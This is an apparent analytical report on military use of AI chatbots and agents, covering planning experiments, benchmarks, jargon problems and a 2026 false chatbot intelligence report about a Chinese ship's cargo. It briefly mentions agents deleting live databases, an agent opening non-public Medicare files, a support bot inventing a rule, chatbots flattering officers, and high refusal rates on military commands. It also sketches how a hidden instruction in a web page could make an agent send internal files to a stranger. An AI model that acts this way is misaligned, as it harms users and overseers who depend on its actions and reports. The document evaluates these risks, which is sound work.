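In 2025, the Air Force ran a separate series of experiments, the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), that measured quality as well as speed. Battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, worked on simulated problems such as choosing how to attack a target. Software from several companies produced plans for the same kind of problem, and the Air Force compared the results.

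The early results were mixed. In September 2025, a general involved in the work said that the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people had taken about 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's plans were not workable. He described subtle flaws, such as a sensor that did not suit the weather.

The Air Force reported much better results after the third experiment. People took about 19 minutes on average, and 48 percent of their plans were workable. The best software's plans were workable 97 percent of the time, and software recommendations came up to 90 percent faster, which would mean about two minutes.

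This is the strongest published evidence for military AI planning, because the people made far more mistakes than the software. The right standard for an agent is how well real staff officers perform, mistakes included. But the Air Force compared the best software with the average of the people, and it does not seem to have published the scenarios or the scoring in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the test. It is also unclear how much of the software relied on language models, so the result may be a poor guide to how a chatbot such as GenAI.mil would perform.

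Even if 97 percent of plans are workable, staff still have to check them. If failures are independent, a set of ten plans has about a 26 percent chance of containing at least one bad one. An officer who picks the most attractive plan could pick a bad one, particularly if it looks attractive because it ignores the weather. As far as the Air Force has said, the experiments also used simulated problems with no enemy trying to mislead the software.

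### Which civilian failures came back

The pilot programs had some of the same problems as civilian users, though only the milder ones. Staff received text that looked finished but needed correction, which office workers call "workslop". Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, warned of this in Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), along with false citations like those for which a court sanctioned two New York lawyers in 2023. Civilian firms have also mishandled sensitive data. One speaker at Hetrick's conference described a hospitality company whose personnel staff uploaded confidential records through WhatsApp after the app added an AI feature. The military built NIPRGPT to prevent similar disclosures.

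No public report seems to describe a GenAI.mil agent deleting a live database, ordering the wrong parts or giving away stock. This is only weak evidence that military agents are safer, because the agents Schaeffer described could not have done any of those things without access to a database or an ordering system, which they did not have.

Invented facts are harder to assess. Users said they worried about hallucination, and the corporal stressed that people must check whatever the portal produces, but the published accounts of GenAI.mil describe few specific wrong answers. Gemini may rarely make mistakes on this kind of work, users may fix the mistakes without reporting them, or they may not notice them. A count of corrections would help to separate the first two explanations. To find the errors that nobody notices, an evaluator would have to check finished documents against their sources.

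The pilots' public reports also omit the problem of outdated documents, which the civilian record suggests somebody should look for. Agents that users build themselves share this risk with Staff Sgt. Star. A user may upload this year's regulation and then move to another post, leaving nobody to update it. With hundreds of thousands of agents, this must happen often. The department could have each agent stop working after a few months unless somebody confirms that its documents are current.

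The other is flattery. Burke worries that chatbots will become a personal "yes man" for senior officers, who already hear little disagreement. Anthropic's shop agent had a similar weakness when it kept granting discounts, and a planning chatbot could do more harm by praising a weak plan. An evaluator could easily test for this by submitting the same flawed plan twice, once as a junior officer's work and once as the general's, and checking whether the criticism is softer for the general.

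Schaeffer's complaints suggest what agents will be able to do next. He wants them to send their own briefs, produce files reliably and search the office's records, and Stanley says the department is rethinking how it fits agents into its work. These changes would save a lot of time, but each would give an agent some of the access that the Replit and PocketOS agents had. Schaeffer's morning brief, for example, relies on public web pages that anyone can write. If one of those pages contains a hidden instruction today, the worst likely result is a bad brief that one person reads. Once the agent can also search internal files and send email, the same instruction could make it send those files to a stranger.

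## Military jargon and scarce training data

An agent that does office work well in a company may do the same work worse in a military headquarters, because the text that developers can collect to train models covers companies far better than armies. The reservist whose GenAI.mil training plans lacked the Army's doctrinal terms had a mild version of this problem. How much worse an agent does depends on whether the knowledge it needs is in public doctrine, restricted documents, or records of rare events.

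### What models have and have not read

Armed forces publish a great deal of doctrine. For *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) collected 8,119 public US military documents containing about 126 million tokens (words or parts of words). Developers have probably trained commercial models on most of this material, but it is a tiny part of the trillions of tokens in a large model's training data. A model may therefore have learned the military meaning of a term and still favour the civilian one.

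Most restricted text is missing from models' training data, including classified procedures, many weapon manuals and some message formats. For example, allied aircraft, ships and missile batteries share what they detect over a data link called Link 16, and the full US standard for its messages is not public. A model trained on press articles can explain what Link 16 is for, but if asked what a particular bit in a message stands for, it will probably make up an answer.

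For major war, the problem is scarce training data. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) argue in *AI Command and Staff* that war is full of events with little or no precedent, such as an unexpected enemy tactic, and that a model with no relevant data could fail suddenly. Historians have written a lot about past wars, but they rarely preserve the fuel requests, corrected orders and delivery times of a headquarters under attack, whereas a delivery firm produces similar records every day.

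Developers can fill some of this gap with simulations. In *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, Zhang and Li (2025) had models write reports on simulated battles for a Chinese state electronics group. They used five versions of one scenario and ran each ten times. Simulated battles are easy to repeat, but they cannot include an enemy tactic that nobody programmed.

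### One acronym, three meanings

Suppose an officer in a joint headquarters tells an agent, "Chase the ATO, we need it by 1800." An air planner would take ATO to mean an air tasking order, which assigns missions to aircraft. A software manager would take it to mean an authorization to operate, the security approval a program needs before it can run on a military network. In the British Army, an ATO is an ammunition technical officer, who disposes of bombs. Similarly, AAR means after-action review to an American soldier and air-to-air refuelling to a NATO tanker crew.

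A colleague would know which ATO the officer meant from the officer's job. An agent would usually know too if its software gave the model the sender's job title and earlier messages. Given only the one sentence, the model may pick the wrong meaning and send a well-written email to the wrong office. Companies also have ambiguous abbreviations (a PO can be a purchase order or a product owner), but a joint headquarters combines several services, each with its own abbreviations.

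Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, report that a NATO research team stressed that chatbots need accurate knowledge of military jargon. In their own trial, Microsoft Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well without any military-specific training. Summarising is easier than acting on a short message, because a long document often explains its terms.

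A headquarters could measure how much its jargon lowers an agent's success rate by giving the agent 200 routine requests twice, once as the staff wrote them and once with every abbreviation spelled out, and comparing the results.

### Old defence software

Coding agents do best in languages such as Python, which have vast numbers of example programs online. The US Air Force wrote much of its older aircraft software in JOVIAL, a language from around 1960 with very little public code.

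Suppose a technician asks an agent to make an old radar program display a warning when an aircraft climbs above 30,000 feet. The program is written in JOVIAL, which lets programmers save space by packing several values into one unit of memory. The program stores altitude in nine bits, in hundreds of feet, so 30,000 feet is stored as 300. This is explained only in a paper manual. The agent writes a line that compares the stored number with 30,000. The line looks correct, but nine bits cannot hold a number above 511, so the warning never appears.

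On a modern web application, the agent could run the program, see the test fail and try again. An old military program may run only on the aircraft's own computer or on a test rig in a locked laboratory, so the agent wouldn't get that feedback. Some banks have similar trouble with old, poorly documented software. Nobody seems to have published a test of coding agents on JOVIAL, so it is unknown how much worse they perform on it.

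### Defense Llama's bomb advice

Defense Llama, an early attempt to give a model military knowledge, is now mostly of historical interest. DefenseScoop reported in *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) that officials were already trying the model on classified networks. Scale AI said on its product page, *Defense Llama*, that training on doctrine, the law of war and Pentagon policy enabled the model to answer accurately.

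The company's website also showed a sample exchange in which a user asked which guided bombs an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while minimising collateral damage. The model suggested three bombs of 500 to 2,000 pounds, including a "GBU-31(V)1", which it described as a penetrator bomb (Keegan, *Military chatbot powered by Meta AI is pitched as a friendly airstrike*).

Munitions and targeting experts told The Intercept (2024) that the answer was useless. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb-disposal technician, said that the "(V)1" was wrong for the warhead described and that the United States has no 500-pound penetrator. The experts also objected that the model had answered a bad question, since nobody can choose a bomb sensibly without knowing more about the building. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who runs an arms research firm, thought the answer was most dangerous for non-specialists,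 who would be less likely to question its technical details.

Scale AI replied that the example did not represent what the deployed product could do, and later captioned it "for demo purposes only". The example shows that an answer can sound expert and still have the wrong suffix on a bomb's name. But one advertisement can't establish an error rate, and the model behind it is more than two years old.

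### EdgeRunner 20B and its claim of parity

A year later, a start-up claimed that a small model with military training could match one of the best general models. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) further trained an open model from OpenAI on 1.6 million records made from military documents and websites. The resulting model is small enough to run without a network connection. They compared it with GPT-5 on four sets of questions, at three settings for how much the models reason before answering. The table gives the results at the medium setting.

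| Test set | Questions | EdgeRunner's errors compared with GPT-5's | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (mainly infantry) | 180 | 27% fewer | tie |
| Combat medic | 446 | 32% more | tie |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 39% more | tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% fewer | win |

Across all three settings, EdgeRunner had three wins, two losses and seven ties. A tie here means only that the difference could easily be due to chance. On the cyber questions, for example, the standard error was larger than the 39 percent difference, so the test was too small to show whether the models were equally good.

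FitzGerald and colleagues published only relative error rates. A 5 percent reduction in errors could mean a fall from 40 percent to 38 or from 10 percent to 9.5, and a headquarters would need to know which. The researchers keep the questions secret for national security reasons, though US military personnel can ask to audit them. Another language model graded the answers. Three of the four test sets came from the same process that produced the training data, although the company removed close duplicates and Army officers vetted the questions.

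Every author works for EdgeRunner AI, founded by Tyler Saltsman, the veteran who warned about what GenAI.mil users were pasting into their prompts. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* describes the company's agent, WarClaw, and its agreements with special operations forces. It also cites a paper Saltsman co-wrote in which well-known models refused about 98 percent of military commands. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found far fewer refusals in *WARBENCH*, which gave nine models 136 battle scenarios. GPT-5.4 Pro refused most often, at 18 percent. The two studies used different prompts, but a buyer shouldn't assume that general models reject nearly all military work.

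### A newer benchmark

Park and colleagues published their benchmark in September 2026. It is independent of EdgeRunner, but the South Korean defence company Hanwha Systems provided 96 percent of the funding and employs three of the authors. GPT-5 answered 92 percent of the benchmark's 973 multiple-choice questions correctly. A much smaller model scored 72 percent before military training and 86 percent after it.

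GPT-5 had also screened the questions for validity and difficulty, which may have favoured it. Five practitioners from a defence company checked a sample of 400 questions and found them acceptable. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the best current models may well score higher. The questions come from public doctrine and news, so the scores are almost no evidence of how well models understand restricted manuals.

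Even 92 percent accuracy may not be enough for an agent. If errors were independent, a task that depends on five such facts would have only a 66 percent chance of going right. Everyday tasks may need easier facts, though, because the researchers removed easy questions.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) is more critical. It tested 21 commercial models on 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics rules, and reports "critical gaps" in the models' safety.

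### What training, retrieval and glossaries can supply

Further training works well for public doctrine. In Park and colleagues' experiment, reading doctrine raised the small model's multiple-choice score from 72 to 79 percent, and practice on questions with model answers raised it to 85. A final stage, which taught it to prefer good answers to poor ones, added one more point. But somebody has to train the model again whenever the Army changes a manual, and repeat the whole process for each new base model. A model trained on classified manuals might also reveal their contents, so it would need the same protection as the manuals.

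Retrieval, which Staff Sgt. Star uses, is better for restricted or changing text because the documents stay outside the model, but it still depends on the search finding the right ones. If an air planner asks about an ATO, meaning an air tasking order, the software may return the rules for an authorization to operate, which is the approval to run software.

A glossary is the easiest remedy for jargon. It can list every meaning of ATO with the office that uses it, and the agent can ask which is meant when two fit. But the glossary won't include a nickname that a unit made up last month, and a definition of a movement table doesn't enable a model to calculate one.

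The agent needs a separate program that it can call for calculations. Zhang and Li gave their models tools for calculating hit rates and drawing charts, and split the work into smaller steps. For one type of report, the average score that human graders gave the same model rose from 6.3 to 8.3 out of 10. Zhang and Li made these changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the tools alone helped.

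### Passing the exam and planning the move

The best evidence that general models have closed the gap comes from the US Army War College, which teaches senior officers. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that faculty gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the college's oral exam in early 2026, without course materials. All four passed, with average grades from B+ to A, but there were only eight examiners, and all of them knew they were examining AI. EdgeRunner's results also suggest this, because if special training brings a small model only roughly level with GPT-5, GPT-5 probably knows most of the public doctrine already.

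But the exam also exposed errors in military jargon. Gemini said the joint forces' concept was called multidomain operations, which is the Army's concept, and ChatGPT said an outdated process for deciding what to buy was current. All four models tended to give way when examiners challenged them, so a colonel who is wrong about a term might talk an agent out of the right answer.

Models have done worse when staff tried to plan with them. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a week-long war game in May 2025 with Donovan, a Scale AI system. When players asked for movement times, Donovan guessed instead of calculating them. It also could not reason about maps. The contract paid for licences but not further development, so the faults remained.

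In a game that July, Donovan proposed a plan that ignored resource limits. Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team took thirty minutes to notice, and even then one member said, "The machine said it was okay." A doctrine quiz would not have caught this, because the plan looked valid and its fault was an omission.

These failures are weaker evidence about current agents. In the July game Donovan ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a newer agent can call a route-planning program. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They also describe an exercise about a Chinese cyber-attack in which Donovan never mentioned Taiwan, which they attribute to the limits of its training data. That explanation is doubtful, because Taiwan comes up often in public writing about China. The model may have kept to the scenario, which didn't mention Taiwan, and the students left it out too.

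The evidence on major war is also mixed. Li and colleagues took their scenarios from conflicts since 1945, and every model did best on wars between states. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 0.93 out of 1 on those and 0.81 on insurgencies. Li and colleagues suggest the reason is that wars between states are better documented. This counts against the idea that models have little knowledge of conventional war, but scores on past wars don't measure how well a model would perform in a new one. The three judges were also among the language models being graded.

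### Where civilian success rates are too high

Civilian success rates probably overstate only slightly how well an agent will summarise public regulations, draft routine memos and search policy for the military. The text for these tasks is public or supplied to the model, and the War College results suggest that general models handle military language fairly well.

Civilian success rates probably far overstate how well an agent will change old software, fill in restricted message formats or act on terse messages between services. A headquarters can narrow the gap by supplying the manuals, a glossary and a way to test the agent's work, and it should then measure success again. Success with movement tables depends less on the model's training data than on whether the agent can use a program that calculates them. No civilian task is similar enough to staff work in a major war to provide a useful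 rate.

A failure rate measured in civilian use also applies only to the model that was tested. A unit cut off from the network may have to use a small model on a laptop, while most companies can use a large one online. Li and colleagues tested three small models without special military training. The models' decisions complied with the law of war in only 31 to 39 percent of the cases where it applied, compared with 85 to 92 percent for the leading commercial models. When the researchers compressed the small models to run faster, compliance fell to between 8 and 15 percent.

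## The false report on a Chinese ship and whether staff checks catch errors

The war gamers who planned with Donovan took half an hour to notice that it had ignored resource limits. Defenders of military AI say that real headquarters also catch models' mistakes, through doctrine, checklists and several layers of staff. The best public test of this claim is an incident in the spring of 2026, when a chatbot misidentified a ship's cargo and US forces came close to an armed boarding. The incident came to light only months later.

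### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, an analyst at Special Operations Command was working on intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.

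The analyst asked a chatbot about it. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, a detailed summary of CNN's report, the chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and produced the false finding that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

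Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

The tool was a chatbot, not an agent, so the incident is evidence about false statements and how people check them, but not about agents that take forbidden actions. An agent with access to the reporting system could have done the analysis, filled in the form and sent it. That would have removed one chance to catch the error, although the analyst missed that chance in this case.

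### What the public accounts leave open

Every public account goes back to the CNN story, which relies on four unnamed people. Many outlets have repeated it without confirming it. Novosti's *Umalo da izbije rat SAD i Kine*, a Serbian summary, has the clearest count of what the sources said. All four described the planned operation, two described the armed boarding party, and two said aircraft were in the air. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not respond to CNN. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* adds that Central Command, which runs US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either.

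One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", though The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes the two remarks to different people. The remark about war is a judgement, and Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that too little is public to say whether a clash would have followed.

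Nobody has identified the chatbot. CNN could not tell whether it was a commercial product or a government one, and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that it is unclear whether it was GenAI.mil. If the chatbot searched government databases itself, it was almost certainly a government system on a classified network. If the analyst supplied the classified material, as The Indian Express reports, it could have been any chatbot, including a commercial one that should never have received classified text. Whether the chatbot was commercial or government may matter more for security than for accuracy. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

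The actual cargo is also unknown, so it is hard to say which check should have caught the error. If the chatbot invented an item, anyone who compared the report with the manifest would have seen the problem. But it may instead have misread a real item. Frequency converters, for example, control motor speed in ordinary factories, but they can also drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. If the manifest listed frequency converters and the report described centrifuge components, a quick comparison might not have revealed the error. Somebody would have had to know the equipment or ask who had ordered it.

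### The checks a report normally passes

The US intelligence agencies have written standards for analysis, Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain how uncertain they are, and keep evidence apart from judgement. Practice varies between commands, and an urgent report gets fewer reviews than a long study. But a report that could start an operation would normally pass something like these checks:

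1. The analyst compares each statement with the source material.
2. A supervisor reviews the draft and approves its release.
3. Specialists comment on technical claims, such as what a component is for.
4. The intelligence staff of the headquarters that receives the report compare it with other reporting.
5. Planners and lawyers ask whether the evidence justifies the operation.
6. The commander approves the operation, and the staff look at the evidence again before forces go in.

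In the ship case the analyst's own check failed. Preparations went ahead, so the next four checks either failed or never happened. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no information on which verification procedures anyone applied, which makes it hard to tell what should change. If a supervisor, a nuclear engineer and a receiving staff all read the report and accepted it, additional staff checks do little to catch this kind of error. If the analyst sent it straight out, the later checks went untested, and the remedy is to make people use them.

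Officials caught the error at the very end, when, according to Perfil, they went back to the original data and found inconsistencies. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts", but the other summaries do not. Nobody has explained why the officials rechecked the data. Finding the error was luck if it depended on one officer's hunch, but if US forces always re-examine the evidence before they board a foreign ship, the system worked as designed, though late.

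One success is also weak evidence of how often a check succeeds. A final check that catches only one false report in five could still have caught this one. One of CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but did not say how many or who caught them.

US officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. The Pentagon has an office for responsible AI, but Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that it had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were unfinished. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't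 always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project once it was in use. The projects were weapons and tools in development, some at an early stage, so the survey is poor evidence about an analyst's chatbot. Still, the survey makes it less likely that a central office was watching how analysts used AI.

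### Three reviewers and a shared mistake

If three reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, one false report in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). People who count layers of staff review usually have this calculation in mind.

Now suppose that 5 percent of errors fool all three at once, perhaps because the report looks right and none of the reviewers has the manifest. Each reviewer still misses 10 percent overall, which means that each misses about 5.3 percent of the remaining errors for unrelated reasons. The share that gets through is

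0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 50 false reports in 1,000. Nobody could discover this by testing the reviewers one at a time, because their individual scores are the same as before.

| Share of each reviewer's misses that all three have in common | False reports that get past all three |
|---|---|
| none | 1 in 1,000 |
| a tenth | about 11 in 1,000 |
| half | about 50 in 1,000 |
| all | 100 in 1,000 |

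The headquarters gains more from a mediocre check that uses different evidence than from another careful reader of the report. In the 5 percent example, a fourth reviewer of the same kind would make almost no difference. But if someone read the manifest without looking at the report and caught only half of the errors that fooled everyone else, the number getting through would fall from about 50 to about 25.

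The figures are invented, and no armed force seems to have published real ones. A headquarters could collect its own by planting false reports in an exercise and comparing the number that nobody catches with the number expected by chance.

Software can also create the appearance of agreement. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical military exercise with a fictional missile strike. One AI assistant summarises the strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. If the label marking the strike as an exercise is lost along the way, an officer sees three consistent documents about an event that never happened. Asking a fourth assistant for a second opinion would probably produce the same story.

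### Why the report was easy to believe

The format probably made the error easier to believe. Ynet notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable. A standard format never proved that a report was true, but an analyst who had to type out the sources had a reason to look at them again. When software fills in the form, the report looks just as careful without that work. The software may also have removed a "possibly" from the chatbot's answer, though nobody has reported that it did.

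Automation bias may explain the analyst's mistake, but it can't fully explain the readers' mistake. The report looked like any other, and they trusted the analyst, apparently without knowing that a chatbot had identified the cargo. A label saying so might have made them more careful, though the effect might fade once every report carried one.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored the instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. In a later experiment by the researchers, pairs made about as many of these errors as people working alone. Students monitoring instruments are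 very different from intelligence analysts, but the result for pairs suggests that adding a second person may not be enough to catch errors.

Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI adds to the pressure to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it more. These are opinions, not measurements. But younger analysts may also know the tools' faults better than their supervisors do.

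Expectations can mislead a whole staff at once. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI may present leaders' own assumptions back to them as objective analysis. The same could happen to an analyst. The United States was fighting a war over Iran's nuclear programme, so it would have been natural to ask "Could any of this be for nuclear weapons?", and that wording would have made a yes more likely. The analyst's question is not public. Whatever it was, everyone who later read the report was fighting the same war and feared a shipment of nuclear parts.

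### Reliable organisations and normal accidents

Scholars have argued since the 1980s about whether good organisation can make dangerous work safe. The political scientist Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley studied air traffic control, a nuclear power company and US aircraft carriers, all of which did hazardous work with few serious accidents. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, several people watch every landing, crews train constantly, and even the most junior sailor on the flight deck has a duty to halt operations if they see a danger. Part of the explanation is that there are several layers of checking, and part is that people at each layer can stop the work.

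The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he set out the theory that Scharre drew on. It concerns systems whose parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee, and in which one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. In such a system, an extra safety device adds another part that can fail.

In the ship incident, the error took a simple path from chatbot to analyst to commanders, without any surprising interaction. The operation also had slack, because aircraft can turn round. If the false report had gone straight into software that assigns forces, staff would have had less time to catch it.

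Scott Sagan compared both theories with the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow. One of his examples is a check that nearly caused the disaster it was meant to prevent. In 1968 a B-52 bomber was flying near Thule Air Base in Greenland, partly to watch the early-warning radar there and help commanders tell an attack on it from a broken communications link. It caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. A nuclear explosion there would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

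Sagan's 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* describes three ways added protection can make an organisation less safe. It can introduce a fault that affects everything at once, encourage people to take more risks because they feel protected, or make them less careful because each assumes somebody else will catch the error. If one reviewer at a headquarters misses 5 percent of errors when working alone, and two who count on each other miss 25 percent each, the pair will miss 6.25 percent even if their mistakes are unrelated, which is more than the one reviewer missed alone.

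La Porte found that many people on an aircraft carrier watch the same landing and still take care, which is good evidence against the claim that people always get careless when others are also checking. But everyone on a flight deck sees within seconds whether a landing went wrong, while a reviewer who approves a false intelligence report may never find out it was false. I therefore think La Porte's findings apply better to the boarding party than to the people who checked the report.

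### Six minutes at NORAD

On 9 November 1979 the headquarters of NORAD, the US-Canadian air-defence command, sent out a recording of a simulated missile attack as if it were real. Air-defence aircraft took off. Eurasia Review cites a US diplomatic account from the time that says built-in checks exposed the false warning in under six minutes. The aircraft, which had carried no nuclear weapons, returned, and no strategic nuclear unit had raised its alert level.

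Several command centres had seen the attack on their screens, but their agreement did not confirm it because they were all receiving data from NORAD's computers. Asking the satellite and radar stations directly was the useful check, and they had detected no missiles. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another false warning, and some bomber crews started their engines before staff established that the sensors had again detected no missiles.

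NORAD's officers had an easier question to answer than the officials who dealt with the ship. A real missile attack would have appeared on sensors that did not depend on the faulty computer, whereas no satellite can see inside a shipping container. The officers had also practised for false warnings. In both successful checks, though, people stopped studying the message and went back to the evidence it was supposed to rest on.

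### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Scott Snook, an Army officer, studied the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000).

In theory, the helicopters were well protected. An AWACS radar aircraft was there to track everything in the area. The helicopters carried radios and equipment to identify them as friendly, and the fighter pilots were required to look at a target before firing.

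But the helicopters were transmitting the identification code for flights outside the zone, and they were on a different radio channel from the fighters. The fighters also got no steady friendly response from an encrypted signal, and investigators never established why. The AWACS crew had spoken to the helicopters earlier but did not warn the fighters about them. The lead pilot flew past at high speed and mistook the Black Hawks, which had extra fuel tanks, for Soviet-made Hinds. When he asked his wingman to confirm, the wingman replied that he could see two helicopters, and the leader took this as agreement. The wingman later testified that he had expected Hinds because his leader had reported them, and that he had seen nothing to contradict the report.

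Several of these failures happened because the Army helicopters and Air Force fighters operated almost separately. The helicopter crews did not know about the second code, kept to their own channel, and were not on the fighters' schedule. The wingman should have checked the target independently, but his judgment depended on what the leader had just told him. The AWACS carried extra instructors to help a new crew, and Snook thinks this made it less clear who was supposed to speak up. This fits Sagan's point about people who count on each other.

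Snook calls the underlying process *practical drift*. Each group adjusts the written procedure to suit its daily work, and each adjustment makes sense locally. The adjustments cause trouble when the groups have to work together and each assumes that the others still follow the rules. In northern Iraq, the rules barred everyone from the zone until fighters had searched it, but helicopter crews had got used to going in first.

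Something similar may have happened with the report on the ship. If an analyst lets a chatbot interpret a manifest and fill in the form, the completed form is no longer evidence that a person compared the report with its sources, but readers still assume that someone did.

### When somebody notices and nobody stops

Catching an error helps only if someone acts on it. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea, hitting one and missing the other. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the first clear warning outside the cruiser came from a legal officer in the strike group, who noticed friendly markings on a contact that others had treated as an incoming missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that someone then called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio,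 but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

The warning was independent because the lawyer was not part of the team that had made the mistake, but it came too late for the first jet. This happened in a naval strike group, close to the kind of organisation La Porte admired, so even a culture in which anyone may halt a landing does not guarantee a quick halt in combat.

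In another case, a US strike in February 2026 hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed nearly 200 children and adults. CNN had reported that commanders disregarded a warning that their intelligence was badly out of date, according to the news agency Report. The headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* refers to a missed note that identified the site as a school.

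Three Democratic senators have asked for inspector-general investigations of the Minab strike and the ship report. Their letter cites public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on the outdated data, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* points out that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. If CNN's account is right, somebody had already found the problem and the commanders went ahead with the strike, so better detection would not have saved the school.

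### Which military checks deserve credit

The civilian cases had much weaker checks. No person or program checked the commands Replit's agent sent to the live database. Railway deleted PocketOS's data without asking for confirmation, and Cursor's support bot sent its invented rule straight to customers. In each case, the people harmed by the error discovered it. Military officials were the first to discover the error in the ship report, which is an advantage. Some civilian firms can check an agent's work internally too, since Anthropic's shop had a person who checked purchases.

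Both the ship error and the NORAD error were caught mainly because people checked the original material. This kind of check works against a model's errors because it does not depend on how convincing the model's text is. It would work better if the person checking had to write down what the manifest showed before reading the report's conclusion, and then compared the two.

The time needed to prepare a boarding party also helped, because officials could look again and still recall the aircraft. Boarding would have been a partial check too, since sailors who opened the containers would have found out what was in them, but only after boarding a Chinese ship at gunpoint. A missile strike on the same ship would have left no such chance to discover the error.

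I would give little credit to the report's format, its signatures, or the number of people who received it. These may serve other purposes, but each adds protection against a false finding only if the person involved looks at different evidence.

A headquarters could properly check the few reports that might lead it to board a foreign ship. It could name one officer who must open the source material, consult an expert if the claim is technical, and have the power to stop the operation. Targeting is harder to check because of the volume. For the 1,000 targets reported on the first day of the Iran campaign, a 30-minute check of each would take 500 hours, or about 21 people working for 24 hours without a break. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran the Maven programme, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that the targeting career field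 had withered over two decades, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

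## Secrecy and learning from failures

Other headquarters could learn from the false report on the Chinese ship only if somebody told them about it. The public learned of it from CNN's unnamed sources in September 2026, months after officials called off the boarding. The Replit deletion became public within about a day because the user posted about it and the company's chief executive replied publicly. These two cases suggest that companies are more open about failures than armed forces are, though civilian disclosure can be slow too.

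### How long the news took

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it twelve weeks later, on 10 September.

| Failure | Date | Who learned of it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | 18 July 2025 | the public, within about a day |
| PocketOS deletion | 24 April 2026 | the public, within ten minutes |
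| Files on the Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | the Australian government, after 84 days |
| False report on the ship | spring 2026 | the public, after roughly three to six months |

A delay like the one in the Medicare case can happen because the company didn't notice what its agent did, which is a monitoring problem, or because it noticed and waited to tell anyone. The two dates don't show how much of the 84 days was due to each.

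News travelled fastest when the person harmed noticed at once and was free to speak. Replit's user and the founder of PocketOS had both lost data and had good reason to ask for help in public, but the owner of a web portal may see nothing unusual when an agent opens a file. In the ship case, the people who knew worked for the organisation that had made the mistake, and they could lose their security clearances or face harsher punishment for talking about it. A company may also keep quiet if its agent damages only its own records.

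The date the public heard about a failure is also a poor measure of what an armed force learned from it. Special Operations Command may have warned all its analysts the day after the boarding was called off, or it may have told nobody.

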